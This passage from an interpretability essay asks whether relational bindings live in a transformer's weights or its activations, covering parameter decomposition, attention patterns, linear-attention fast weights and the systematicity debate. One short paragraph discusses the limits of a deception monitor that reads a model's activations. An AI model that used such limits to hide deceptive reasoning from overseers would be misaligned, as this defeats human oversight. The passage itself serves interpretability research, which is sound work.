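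Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. The first compares how an answer's score responds to a small change in a's vector and to the same change in b's. These responses should match under the Pizza algorithm, which uses only the average of the two vectors. Their similarity was 99.37% in one network and 33.36% in the other. The second measures how much the correct answer's score depends on the distance between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower values mean stronger dependence. The networks scored 0.17 and 0.85, respectively. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the first network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

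So a list of input features doesn't determine the algorithm. A list that also covered later layers would differ between the networks, since midpoints would appear in only one of them, but it still wouldn't contain the step that turns two points into a midpoint. The networks also differ in architecture, not just in learned weights. The Pizza network's attention was fixed at constant values, which removed the easiest way to multiply.

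*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network use the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Since the modulus, 59, is prime, the networks can't use true remainders, but their neurons do something close. In one group of neurons in a Pizza network, a neuron that responds strongly to a also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4. Each group therefore narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups single out one. When the inputs are suitably renumbered, neurons from the Pizza network look almost identical to simpler ones.

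Both findings can be right because the networks share an algorithm at a coarse level of description and differ at a finer one, just as two programs can sort a list by the same method with different instructions. Either way, the operation is in the connections, not in the list of circles. But a claim that a circuit contains "the" rule for combining features should specify the level of description.

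### Relations as linear maps

Stored facts such as which capital belongs to which country are closer to what the binding critique is about. The fixed linear map that Wattenberg and Viégas mention would represent a relation as

o ≈ Rs + b

where s is the subject's vector (France), o is the object's (Paris), and R and b belong to the relation. The same R and b should take Italy to Rome.

Hernandez and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They obtained R by measuring how the model's output vector changes when the subject's vector changes slightly. Such maps reproduced the model's answers for a variety of factual, commonsense and linguistic relations, but failed for many others, even though the model answered correctly.

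This is evidence that the path from subject to object is often simple. It's weaker evidence about the weights, because R summarises many layers of computation on particular prompts and may not resemble any single matrix in the model.

A weight matrix could also store the pairs more directly:

W = Paris·Franceᵀ + Rome·Italyᵀ + …

If the country vectors are perpendicular and have length one, multiplying W by France gives Paris. This is the table of products that paired birds with mammals, but it is now stored in the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. *Paper Summary*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses "Paris is the capital of France" as an example of knowledge that weights might encode and that one should be able to remove without affecting prompts that don't need it. But a trained matrix is a grid of numbers, with nothing to mark where one term ends and the next begins.

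### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition tries to recover the terms. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a version of it to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix. For an input vector x, it outputs U(V·x), so it reads how much of x lies along V and writes that amount along U. In the example above, one term would read "France" and write "Paris". These terms are the parameter components. (Bushnaq and colleagues call them subcomponents and reserve "component" for groups of them, which they seldom needed.) A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

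Countless sets of rank-one matrices add up to any given W. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a set with four properties:

1. The components add up to the original weights. A remainder term takes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
2. On any one input, the model needs as few components as possible.
3. The needed components suffice to produce the model's output, whatever one does with the others.
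4. Each component is as simple as possible. Rank one is a start, but two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix, so training also penalises components that the model needs often.

The third property is the hardest to achieve. A second network takes the model's activations as input and gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. Training multiplies each component by a mask value anywhere from g to 1, so a component with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be fully on, fully off or in between. The masked model has to make nearly the same predictions as the original.

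Switching off every unimportant component at once would be too easy a test. A decomposition could pass it with one component for each training text, which produced the right output for that text alone. Each text would need only one component, but the result would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works. This decomposition would fail the stricter test, because the components for other texts may be partly on and disrupt the output. The stricter test also detects pairs of components that cancel each other out, where removing both changes nothing but removing either one damages the output.

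Nobody can test every combination of masks, so the method tests random masks and masks that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. This adversarial step is the main advance over the group's earlier method.

The decomposition of the test model used 9,972 components across 24 matrices, with an average of 205 needed per token. The components tended to be important in recognisable contexts, such as opening brackets or words about time. The number of components in regular use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 across runs with between half and four times the original number of slots, so extra capacity did not lead to ever finer splitting. Transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for a model's MLP layers, used nearly every extra slot they had.

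The copy is imperfect. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71 (lower is better). With all the components on, the loss was 2.72, but with random masks it was 2.84, and with only the needed components it was 2.94. To put these numbers in context, the original model had reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training, and 2.94 after about 12%. The adversary does far more damage. After 20 optimisation steps it could move the model's predictions away from the original by a divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40.2. (Divergence is zero when two sets of predictions match.)

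Some supposedly unimportant components therefore matter a lot in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from otherwise idle circuits.

### A pair of components that detects "it is"

Attention is where this method has most to say about relations, because an attention score depends on two tokens. Substituting the components into the formula for a head's score between positions i and j gives a sum over pairs, one component from the query matrix and one from the key matrix:

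score(i, j) = Σ (V_Q·xᵢ) (U_Qᵀ R U_K) (V_K·xⱼ)

Here R is a fixed rotation that depends on how far apart the tokens are. The first factor measures how well the current token matches the query component, and the last measures how well the earlier token matches the key component. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, and determines whether the two components interact.

One query component in the model's second layer responds to most copula verbs (verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remained" that link a subject to a description). However, its importance is usually high only when a word such as "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. In "she is", for example, it responds strongly but has little effect.

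Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the reason in the middle factors and found two key components that interact strongly with this query component. One responds to "it", and the other mainly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the middle factor for the "it" component is 2, that "is" matches the query component with strength 3, and that "it" matches the key component with strength 4. This pair of components then adds 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 to the attention score. If "she" replaces "it" and matches the key component with strength 0, the pair adds nothing.

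The pair thus stores a relation between the word "it" and a following copula verb. A list of active features could include "it" and "copula verb" without recording that the model connects them. The connection is strongest in one head and weaker in a second, so a method that treats each head as a unit would have split it.

The detector also often wrongly matches an "is" late in a text with an "it" in an earlier, unrelated sentence. Its weights specify which kinds of word should match, and position has some influence, but the detector does not establish whether a particular "it" is the subject of a particular "is". Later layers may resolve this, a question Bushnaq and colleagues leave for future work.

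Even the search for partners required data as well as weights. Flipping the signs of both U and V leaves a component unchanged, so the middle factor doesn't determine whether a pair raises or lowers attention. Bushnaq and colleagues had to measure the usual sign of each component's response on real text.

### Changing what the weights store

If a component stores an association, rewriting it should change that association and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons. Six components in the third layer respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but little or not at all to colons elsewhere. They kept the read direction of one of these components and replaced its write direction with one that raises the probability of the letter "o". Without further training, the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

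Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that adds a small trained matrix to the model's weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples changed the tokens around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but caused more side effects across the rest of the dataset. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on both measures. They say they chose emoticons because the model had a few components devoted to them. The edit therefore shows that a component can have the role its label suggests, but not that most do or that hand editing is the best way to change a model.

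A later experiment comes closer to a stored relation between two named things. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only the weights that a model uses on chosen inputs and left the rest in a catch-all remainder. They used two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The model, a transformer with 12 layers and 85 million non-embedding parameters, completed both lines correctly.

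The decomposition found 248 components. Some affected only the numpy line, some only the pandas line, and some both. Removing the components specific to these completions stopped the model from producing "np" or "pd" there and left its other predictions almost unchanged.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the write directions between a numpy component and a pandas component, and did the same with a second pair, rescaling the directions to allow for differences in how strongly the components respond. They left all the read directions unchanged. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. Most other predictions hardly changed, even where the model had predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

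The swap is a stronger test than removal because deleting a component can break a behaviour in many ways, while exchanging two outputs should produce one specific error. Training had not rewarded the decomposition for making such swaps possible, but Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs. Feature lists for the original and edited models could both include "numpy", "pandas", "np" and "pd", even though the models differ in which of these leads to which.

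However, these are short phrases that the model has memorised. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect facts about the world to be harder to edit, and they warn that a network may store the same thing in several places. If it does, a decomposition could find one copy and leave the others in the remainder.

### Choosing a decomposition

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone cannot settle which components are the right ones. A small example shows the problem. Take the matrix that copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged. It is the sum of two components, one that reads and writes duck = (1, 0) and one that reads and writes capybara = (0, 1). But it is also the sum of two components that read and write

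(duck + capybara)/√2 and (duck − capybara)/√2

Both sums give the same matrix. If ducks and capybaras usually appear separately, the first decomposition is better because each input needs only one component. If they always appear together and at equal strength, the second is better because it needs only one component, while the first needs two. We can't tell from the matrix which case holds, so that information has to come from the activations.

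Bushnaq and colleagues also use activations, because their method judges importance on real text. But it learns mainly from changes in the model's final predictions, which may be many layers away from the matrix in question. Cao and colleagues tie each component to a feature instead. Their method trains one sparse encoder whose entries do two jobs. As in a sparse autoencoder, the active entries have to rebuild the model's activations. Each entry also switches one component on or off, and the components that are on have to reproduce the output of the weight matrix. At token t, component c contributes

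e = g(v·x), written in the direction u

where g is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not. Every component therefore comes with a feature that shows when the model uses it.

Cao and colleagues then measure how strongly one component feeds another:

Interact(c₁, c₂) = average of (g₂ · e₁) × (u₁ · v₂)

The first factor is high when the first component writes strongly on tokens where the second is active. The second factor compares the direction the first component writes with the direction the second reads. The score is zero if the model never uses the two components together or if the second reads nothing that the first writes, so computing it requires both activations and weights.

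In GPT-2 small, for example, a component active in contexts about NBC, ABC and Fox interacts strongly with one active in news contexts more generally. Cao and colleagues also recovered parts of a well-known circuit that completes sentences such as "Anna and Boris met, and Boris gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. When they removed one query component and one key component from the weights of a head that helps suppress the repeated name, the head largely stopped attending to that name.

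They compared their method with adversarial decomposition, and with a transcoder treated as a form of parameter decomposition, on one weight matrix from each of three language models:

| Method | Measure | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-tied components | Interpretability | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | Interpretability | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial decomposition | Interpretability | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
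| Feature-tied components | Targeted editing | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | Targeted editing | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Adversarial decomposition | Targeted editing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The interpretability test gave a language model four texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20. To test targeted editing, Cao and colleagues removed the components that most affect a chosen feature and measured how far the change was confined to that feature, relative to removing components at random, which scores 1.

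Adversarial decomposition did no better than chance on Gemma and barely better on Qwen, which is a serious problem for a method whose main results come from a much smaller model. The editing test somewhat favours Cao and colleagues' approach, because it takes its target features from a separate sparse autoencoder. Components score well if they match entries in that autoencoder's dictionary, but a component could be real without matching any. However, adversarial decomposition also did poorly on the interpretability test, which doesn't depend on a dictionary.

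How much the dictionary matters depends on whether a model's circuits share one set of features. Imagine a model that represents animals by their attributes. To keep the arithmetic simple, let there be only two attributes, "large" = (1, 0) and "grey" = (0, 1), and let

elephant = 0.8·large + 0.6·grey = (0.8, 0.6)

Some circuits store facts about elephants and read the elephant direction. Others read only the "large" direction, perhaps to compute whether something fits through a door, and also respond to houses. When an elephant appears, the activation vector is (0.8, 0.6). The elephant circuits read 1 from it and the size circuits read 0.8. Both readings are correct, and the computation uses both.

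No single feature list can give the values circuits read for both animals and attributes and still add up to the vector. A list of animals has the entry "elephant, 1", and a list of attributes has the entries "large, 0.8" and "grey, 0.6". Each list adds up to the whole vector, so combining them gives twice the vector. Halving the values fixes the sum, but the elephant entry becomes 0.5, which no circuit reads. With a thousand animals and fifty attributes, a diagram based on animals would connect the size circuit to every animal, while a diagram based on attributes would connect each elephant circuit to dozens of attributes. Both diagrams would make simple circuits look complicated.

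In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate the claim that activations contain features linearly from the claim that later layers can read those features with linear operations. In the elephant example, circuits can read every animal and every attribute with linear operations, but the further assumption that the features a model reads are also the terms of one sum is false.

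The simplest version of this model has no real concept of an elephant, only a bundle of attributes, so it could represent a small, pink, trunkless elephant only as a different bundle. The argument doesn't depend on that version. Each animal could also have a component of its own, unrelated to any attribute, and the size circuit and the elephant circuits would still read different but overlapping directions.

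The example counts against tying every component to one dictionary, though less than it might seem. In Cao and colleagues' method, the dictionary only decides whether a component is on. The component's strength comes from v·x, so a size component could read 0.8 correctly even if the dictionary gave "large" some other value. Sparsity is a harder problem, because their three-model comparison allowed an average of 32 active components per token, and representing an elephant with its own entry and fifty attributes would exceed that. A method that starts from the weights, such as Bushnaq and colleagues', can in principle find the elephant and size directions separately, because different components read them. Neither group tested this case, and the example doesn't show how often real models work this way.

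The example supports the circuits reply's claim that weights contain information missing from a feature list, including which directions count as features. But it undermines the idea that researchers can settle on a vocabulary of features first and then read the circuits. The vocabulary may depend on the circuit, and the duck and capybara matrix shows that the circuit depends on which activations occur.

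These results still make a good case that weights hold stored relations. When Vigouroux and Sharkey exchanged write directions within two pairs of components, the model swapped the abbreviations for the two libraries, on the original prompts and in samples of ordinary code, and most of its other predictions hardly changed. That is much stronger evidence than a linear map that fits a set of country–capital pairs, though it covers only two memorised phrases, not a relation with hundreds of members. A programmer can also make the same exchange within a single file, without changing the model's weights, by writing "import numpy as pd" on the first line, so that "pd" means numpy from then on.

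## Why a binding made in the prompt must be in the network's state

Reading the line "import numpy as pd" doesn't change the model's weights, so the model must store the new meaning of "pd" somewhere else. We can make this argument more exact using the duck and the capybara.

Suppose a language model reads either "The duck is perched on the capybara" or "The capybara is perched on the duck". Then it reads "Which animal is on top?" and answers correctly both times. Let W be the weights, q the question, and s the state, meaning every activation from the scene that later computation can read. In a transformer, s consists of the keys and values at the scene's tokens in every layer, because later tokens can get information about earlier ones only through attention. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe these keys and values as the transformer's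 short-term memory. The answer depends on these three things and nothing else:

answer = F(W, s, q)

1. W is the same for both scenes, because training fixed it beforehand.
2. q is the same for both scenes.
3. If s were also the same, F would give the same answer twice.
4. The answers are different.
5. Therefore s is different.

If the model picks its words at random, the argument applies to the probabilities of the answers.

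Similar reasoning shows that stored relations are in the weights. When Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the outputs for numpy and pandas, the original and edited models completed the same prompt differently, so the difference had to start in the weights.

The proof shows very little about what the state is like. Text files containing the two sentences also differ, but a text file doesn't represent who is on top in any interesting sense.

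The difference doesn't have to be linear either. Suppose a network marks each animal with +1 or −1, and two animals belong together if their marks match. The duck and the capybara then belong together if their marks are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but not if they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No weighted sum of the two marks separates the first two cases from the last two, so a linear probe would fail, and there might be no feature for a sparse autoencoder to find. The difference can also exist even if the network does no work on the relation until the question arrives.

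In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue that ordinary networks are limited in their ability to combine information in new ways as the context requires, because the architecture and weights largely determine where information goes, and both are fixed after training. The proof implies only that if a network with fixed weights does combine information in new ways, the change must come from its activations.

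A defender of the circuits reply can accept all this and still argue in at least four ways that circuits supply the relation.

### Different inputs activate different circuits

Perhaps one circuit is active when the duck is on top and another when the capybara is. The relation would then be encoded in which circuit is active.

This may well be true, but both circuits are in the weights on both occasions. What differs is which one is active, and that depends on the activations. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give a formula that makes the division clear. In a circuit diagram for one prompt, a single attention head contributes this much to the connection from a source feature to a target feature:

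a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) · A(t, s)

The a's are the strengths of the two features, the v's are their directions, and A(t, s) is the head's attention, or how much the target's token position takes from the source's. Only the part in brackets is the same for every prompt. Suppose it equals 0.5, and the features have strengths 4 and 2. If the attention is 0.9 in one prompt, the connection has a strength of 4 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 3.6. If the attention is 0.1 in a second prompt, the connection has a strength of 0.4. The diagram for the first prompt would show a strong connection and the diagram for the second might omit it, although the weights are identical.

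So the claim that different circuits are active is a claim about the network's state, and it can't be an alternative to the claim that the binding is in that state.

### Attention patterns as temporary connections

A better defence is to count the attention pattern in that formula as part of the circuit, since circuits would then change with the scene.

A text of two tokens is enough to show where the pattern comes from. Let duck = (1, 0) and capybara = (0, 1), and suppose that a head's query and key matrices multiply out to

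W_Qᵀ W_K = [3 0; 3 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. With this matrix, any token's score for a duck is 3 and its score for a capybara is 0. In the text "duck capybara", the second token's score for the first token is therefore 3, and its score for itself is 0. The softmax turns these into shares of e³/(e³ + e⁰) ≈ 0.95 and 0.05. If the words change places, so do the shares:

| Text | Second token takes from first | Second token takes from itself |
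|---|---|---|
| duck capybara | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| capybara duck | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The matrix is the same in both rows, but the shares depend on where the duck is.

The attention pattern is an activation, though it is fair to call it a set of connections too, since the network multiplies vectors by it just as it multiplies them by weights. The pattern can't be where the two scenes first differ, because identical input vectors would produce identical patterns. In the first layer, the inputs differ only in word order.

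The attention pattern may also be only part of the binding. A head that always attends to the previous token has the same pattern for both texts, but it moves information about the duck to the capybara's position in the first and information about the capybara to the duck's position in the second. We need both the pattern and the vectors to know what the head has bound to what.

*Attention as Binding* (2025) describes this division in terms of roles and fillers. The key represents a token's role, the value represents its filler, and the attention share measures how strongly the head binds them. The comparison works best when the keys are nearly perpendicular and each query attends to only a few tokens, because otherwise the head returns a blend of several fillers.

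There is some evidence that roles are easier to read from attention than from the vectors on which feature lists are based. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied four older language models and represented each sentence by the vector at a single token. In all four models, the vector for "the lawyer saved the author" was closer to the one for "the author saved the lawyer" than to the one for "the author was saved by the lawyer". People who rated pairs like these judged the sentences with the same meaning to be more similar.

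Denning and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to tell whether the same person did the action in two sentences, and tested them on sentence structures left out of training. Accuracy was mostly below 60% with the sentence vectors, compared with 50% for guessing, and reached 79% with the attention between the main words in one BERT head. In this head, verbs attended more to whoever did the action than to whoever it was done to, across most sentence structures.

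This is encouraging for the second defence, but the comparison isn't quite even. The sentence vectors came from one token, while an attention pattern compares several. The attention test also covered only BERT, because it required a model in which words can attend both forwards and backwards. The head computed its pattern from the vectors at the different words, so those vectors together must have contained the information, even if a linear classifier could hardly detect it at one token.

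### Features at token positions

A defender might object that the binding critique is unfair to language models. Researchers usually list these models' active features separately for each token. For "The duck is perched on the capybara", counting each word as one token, the list has "duck" at position 2 and "capybara" at position 7. For "The capybara is perched on the duck", the positions are swapped, so the list isn't an unordered set.

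This is a good answer to the simplest form of the critique, which works only if researchers add up all the features or ignore where they were active. It also fits the proof, because changing the order of the words changes the state.

But word order and the relation are different things. Denning and colleagues use the pair "the tiger punched the panther" and "the tiger was punched by the panther". The tiger comes first in both sentences but throws the punch only in the first. A list of the words by position would distinguish the sentences, because the second also has "was" and "by", but working out who punched whom from that list still requires knowing how the English passive works.

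A feature's position also doesn't show which entity the feature describes. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the residual stream often devotes part of its space to tokens other than the current one. In stories that describe several people, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that the tokens for the second person carried information about that person in one "slot" and about the previous person in another. If Alice is tall and Bob comes next, a signal for "tall" at Bob's position may describe Alice. A list that recorded only the trait and the position would then assign "tall" to Bob. To avoid this, the list needs separate entries for "tall, this person" and "tall, previous person", which are echo features again.

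A single token can have two bindings, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where "food" is the object of both verbs. Bogdan and Lindsey report that open-weight models performed close to chance on sentences like this, while recent frontier models could parse them, and suggest that the newer models may have developed more sophisticated binding strategies. The position of "food" can't explain those strategies, since both events share it.

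### Binding on demand

So far we have assumed that the model binds in advance, meaning it works out who is on top while it reads the scene. It might instead bind on demand, keeping the words in order and working out the relation only when it is needed. The circuits reply is strongest if the model binds on demand.

Suppose that after the first sentence the state contains nothing about the scene except that "duck" is at position 2, "perched" at position 4, and so on. When the question arrives, one head finds "perched", a second finds the noun before it, and a third copies "duck" into the answer. The weights contain the rule that the noun before "is perched on" refers to the animal on top. A list of features by position would then completely describe the state, and circuits would supply the relation, as argued in the reply.

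The proof allows this because words in a different order produce a different state. Binding on demand therefore needs both the state, which records which sentence the model read, and the weights, which determine what follows from that sentence.

It is hard to tell whether a model binds in advance or only on demand. One approach is to compare different descriptions of the same scene, such as "The duck is perched on the capybara" and "The capybara is underneath the duck". If the model binds in advance, its states after these two sentences should share something that is missing when the capybara is on top. If it binds on demand, the states may not share any such thing until the question arrives.

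A model that can answer the question about both sentences must be able to compute "duck" from either state. In that sense both states always contain the relation, as a text file does for anyone who can read it. The two kinds of binding differ in how much computation remains to be done. Researchers often draw the line at what a linear probe can read, which is convenient but somewhat arbitrary. By that test, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models given a story about objects in boxes gather the relevant facts mainly once the question names a box.

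Even when the model binds on demand, the relation has to affect the activations eventually. We can apply the proof again after the question, just before the answer. The weights are the same and the answers still differ, so the activations that produce the answer must differ too. They may contain very little, though. The last vector might represent only "duck", and one would need to know the question to see that this means "duck on top".

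A language model can also need the relation when there is no question, because it predicts a next token at every position. Completing the text "The duck is perched on the capybara. The animal underneath is a" requires the relation as much as answering a direct question does. How far in advance a model binds can therefore vary from one sentence to the next.

This matters for a deception monitor. If the model has not computed who is deceiving whom, no method can read the answer from its activations, however good the feature list is. The weights would help only by letting the monitor run the model further with a question of its own. If the model's next reply depends on who is deceiving whom, the activations must contain some trace of that relation by the time the model produces the reply.

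### A memory that acts as a weight matrix

A transformer can postpone this work because it keeps a separate key and value for every token, so its memory grows with the text. Other language models use linear attention, which has a fixed-size memory. This memory is an outer-product binding, and it is hard to classify as either weights or activations.

Start with an ordinary attention head and leave out the softmax. The output for a query q is then the sum of the values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query:

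y = Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼᵀ q)

The query is the same in every term, so it can go outside the sum:

y = (Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) q = S q

The network no longer needs the separate keys and values. It can keep the single matrix S and update it after each token t:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

Each product v kᵀ is a table like the one that paired birds with mammals, except that the network builds it while it reads. To see how, suppose an earlier layer has copied each animal's vector to the position of the next animal. At that next position, W_K extracts the current animal as the key, and W_V extracts the previous animal as the value. For "The duck is perched on the capybara", the key is capybara = (0, 1) and the value is duck = (1, 0), so

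S = duck·capybaraᵀ = [0 1; 0 0]

The first animal adds nothing, because no animal came before it. For the other sentence, the key is the duck and the value is the capybara:

S = capybara·duckᵀ = [0 0; 1 0]

Now let the query be the capybara, to find out what is on it. The first matrix gives (1, 0), which is the duck. The second gives (0, 0), because nothing is on the capybara. The trained matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are the same for both sentences.

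Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that this form of attention is equivalent to an early-1990s design in which a "slow" network, trained by gradient descent, writes the "fast" weights of a second network as the input arrives. Here the slow weights are W_Q, W_K and W_V, and S is the matrix of fast weights. Under the definitions used so far, S is an activation because the network computes it from each input. But like a weight matrix, it multiplies a vector and passes on the result.

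The idea responded to the same worry about fixed weights. Irie and Gershman trace this worry to Christoph von der Malsburg and others in the 1980s, who proposed combining slowly and rapidly changing connections. They also point out that in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had considered the opposite, replacing changeable connections with activity circulating through fixed ones.

Fixed size has a cost. As *SWGDN* (2026) explains, all the associations share the same entries, so writing one can disturb the others unless their keys are perpendicular. Simple addition also takes no account of what is already in the memory. If the hen takes the duck's place on the capybara, S becomes

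duck·capybaraᵀ + hen·capybaraᵀ

and asking what is on the capybara gives both birds. Schlag and colleagues addressed this with the delta rule, which first checks what the memory returns for the new key and then writes only the correction:

S_t = S_{t−1} + η (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

With η = 1 and a key of length one, the correction is (hen − duck)·capybaraᵀ. Adding it to S cancels the duck term and leaves only hen·capybaraᵀ.

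The delta rule is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖v − Sk‖². A closely related procedure sets ordinary weights during training. The delta rule differs mainly in that it runs while the model reads the prompt, and its result lasts only as long as the prompt does. S is therefore both learned and computed, so one can't distinguish weights from activations by saying that weights are learned and activations are merely computed.

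Large models now use such memories. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) introduced a refined version of the delta rule called Kimi Delta Attention. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, in November 2026. It uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In the other 24 layers, each query selects up to 2,048 earlier token positions and attends to them directly.

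One kind of layer has a fixed-size memory, so it must store something about the duck and the capybara before any question arrives. It might store their relation, or pairs of positions and words, which would preserve the sentence for later. The other kind can read the original tokens once the question is known, so the architecture allows binding both in advance and on demand.

### Relations on both sides of the line

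One can even describe an ordinary transformer, with its softmax, as if the prompt changed its weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. Suppose attention would send the vector a to the MLP if the scene were missing from the prompt, and that the scene changes this to a + d. The MLP then computes W(a + d). But it would get the same result from a alone if its weights were W + ΔW, where

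ΔW = (Wd) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For example, let W be the identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). Then ΔW = [0 0; 1 0], and multiplying a by W + ΔW gives (1, 1), which is a + d.

Dherin and colleagues stress that this change to the weights is implicit, so it does not put the binding back into them. The hardware never computes ΔW, and the real weights stay as they were. The formula also needs a and d, which are activations, and gives a different ΔW for each token.

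Linear attention makes the choice of description even freer. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives two equivalent interpretations of the memory matrix, as a compressed record of the earlier keys and values or as a set of fast weights. The numbers and what the network does with them are the same under both, so the duck's place on the capybara can be described as being in the network's memory or in its connections.

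Weights and activations can therefore each carry both vocabulary and relations. Trained weights contain relations, such as the one between "numpy" and "np", and vocabulary, since a language model looks up each token's initial vector in a weight matrix. Activations show which words are present, and in an attention pattern or a memory matrix they can also show how those words are related. If "circuit" includes these temporary connections, circuits can carry prompt-specific bindings. But researchers then have to run the model on each prompt and record the connections, because they can't read them from the weights alone.

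## The older dispute over structure in representations and structure in processing

The idea that activations supply a vocabulary and connections supply the relations is older than transformers. Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about a very similar idea from 1988 onwards, using networks tiny by today's standards. The dispute began with an attack on networks as models of the human mind, which contains an objection to the circuits reply.

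### Thoughts that come in families

In the 1980s, connectionists proposed that the mind is a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defended the older view that the mind works on symbols, much as a computer does. They call this view Classical and define it by two claims. The first is that complex mental representations have simpler ones as parts, and their meaning depends on the parts and how they are arranged. The second is that mental processes respond to this arrangement, so that one operation can take any representation of the form "P and Q" and produce P.

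Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument starts from what they call systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because one can memorise any phrase without the others. Native speakers never have such gaps, and Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of most animals. It would be strange to find one that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

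If the two thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same parts, combined by the same rules, we would expect someone who can have one to be able to have the other. We would have no reason to expect this if each thought were a single unit without parts.

Similarly, a network might have a connection that lets it infer P from "P and Q and R" but none that lets it infer P from "P and Q". The design of such networks allows a mind that can simplify statements with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six, or one that can simplify only statements it learned on a particular day.

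### Why a set of active nodes is not enough

A connectionist could try to represent "John loves Mary" by activating three nodes, "John-subject", "loves" and "Mary-object". Fodor and Pylyshyn identified several problems with nodes of this kind, which Wattenberg and Viégas later called echo features.

One problem is that a subset of a sentence's features need not correspond to a phrase in the sentence. "John-subject" and "Mary-object" are two of the three features of "John loves Mary", but "John … Mary" is not a phrase in it.

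A more serious problem, the same one as in the farmyard example, appears when the thought has two clauses. The features for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" also fit "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because "Mary-object" doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated.

One could add features such as "hates-Sally-subject", but the vocabulary would then need about as many entries as the language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Even that vocabulary would not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". Giving the features an internal grammar would solve the problem, but the features would then be Classical symbols.

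The nodes "John-subject" and "John-object" have nothing in common except their spelling. Nothing would require a system with one to have the other, so systematicity would be a coincidence.

This last criticism is accurate for a feature list but less accurate for the network it describes. McCoy and colleagues found that a language model's vectors for the same word in different roles have something in common, which the list discards.

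### What an arrow between two nodes means

Fodor and Pylyshyn reject an argument close to the circuits reply. A defender of networks might say that the connections between nodes may provide the missing structure, since a diagram of nodes and connections looks rather like the tree diagrams linguists use to show how the parts of a sentence fit together.

They compare two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes symbols on a tape. Whenever something of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape, the machine writes P. It relies on the fact that the symbol "A and B" contains the symbol "A".

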